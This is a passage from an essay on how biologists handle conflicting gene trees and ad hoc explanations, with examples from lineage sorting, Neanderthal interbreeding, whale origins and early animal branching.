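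The simple formula leaves something out, possibly natural selection. When a useful variant spreads quickly, the DNA around it spreads too and replaces other copies, so fewer old lineages survive. In 2015 Julien Dutheil and colleagues proposed that this had happened repeatedly on the X chromosome in the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees. That proposal alone would have explained one misfit by inventing another event, but they also found that the parts of the X with the least conflict tend to be parts where living apes have unusually little genetic variation, which is a separate sign of strong selection.

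### When a repair is independently tested

A repair is ad hoc if it removes the conflict and does nothing else. Lutz gives an example from young-Earth creationism. Light reaches us from stars more than a few thousand light years away, so it must have left them before the time when young-Earth creationists say the universe began. Some creationists reply that God created the light already on its way. The same reply would work for stars at any distance, so it gives us nothing new to check.

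Brigandt, following Sober, holds that scientists need independent evidence for their auxiliary assumptions, and quotes Sober's remark that scientists "don't simply invent" them. The evidence doesn't have to be perfect, because testing one assumption requires others, but it must come from something other than the result the assumption is used to defend.

Interbreeding between species is one such assumption. It can make one of the two less common gene trees more frequent than the other, so biologists could invoke it to explain any such difference. In 2010 geneticists found that people from Europe and Asia share more genetic variants with Neanderthals than people from Africa do, and suggested that Neanderthals had bred with the ancestors of Europeans and Asians. Others then tested DNA from a human jawbone about 40,000 years old, found in Romania. The DNA included such long Neanderthal stretches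 that the person must have had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to six generations earlier.

Incomplete lineage sorting can explain conflicting gene trees even in unusual places. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Incomplete lineage sorting of segmental duplications defines the human chromosome 2 fusion*, found it in duplicated DNA at the site where two ancestral chromosomes joined. But it could not explain Coyne's imaginary whale if most of the whale's genes were closer to a tuna's than to a cow's. The ancestors of whales and cows shared a lineage for at least 350 million years after splitting from the ancestors of most fish. Even with a million breeding animals and ten years per generation, the chance that a gene stayed unsorted throughout would be about one in 40 million. A whale has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so we would not expect even one of them to stay unsorted that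 long.

The most variable regions of ape genomes also look much less chaotic than Goodman described. Yoo and colleagues built 1,906 trees from a region full of immune genes, where natural selection can preserve old variants for millions of years. Six species can be arranged in 945 rooted family trees. The researchers found 19 of these arrangements, and three of them accounted for 96% of the trees they built.

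Rana also complains that biologists dismiss anatomical evidence just because it disagrees with DNA. Some may do so, but in the dispute over whales, anatomists changed their minds because of new anatomical evidence. In the 1990s DNA placed whales close to hippos, while many palaeontologists thought that whales came from an extinct group of meat-eating hoofed mammals. In 2001 two teams described early whales that still had hind legs. The whales' ankle bones had a double-pulley shape found in hippos, cows, pigs and their relatives, but not in the extinct group.

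A related objection is that biologists define homologous features as similarities due to common ancestry, then use them to prove common ancestry. Brigandt answers that biologists start from observable similarities, find the evolutionary tree that fits them best, and only then decide which ones came from a shared ancestor. Anatomists were also matching the bones of different animals before Darwin published. In 1843 Richard Owen defined homologous parts, without referring to evolution, as the same organ in different animals, however much it differed in shape or use.

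Rana's third example is that biologists call some DNA uninformative when it gives the wrong tree. This can be justified, because DNA that changes very quickly may change several times at the same position, erasing evidence of earlier changes. But biologists can measure how quickly it changes before they build the tree. If they decide which DNA to discard only after seeing which parts disagree, Rana's accusation is correct.

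Some conflicts remain unresolved. Biologists have argued since 2008 about whether sponges or comb jellies were the first animals to branch off from all the others. Different sets of genes and methods of analysis favour different answers, and each side blames the other's methods. In 2023 one team instead compared which genes lie together on the same chromosomes, and concluded that comb jellies branched off first. Other biologists still favour sponges. The dispute does not threaten common descent, since both groups are animals on either tree, but neither side has yet explained the other's evidence.
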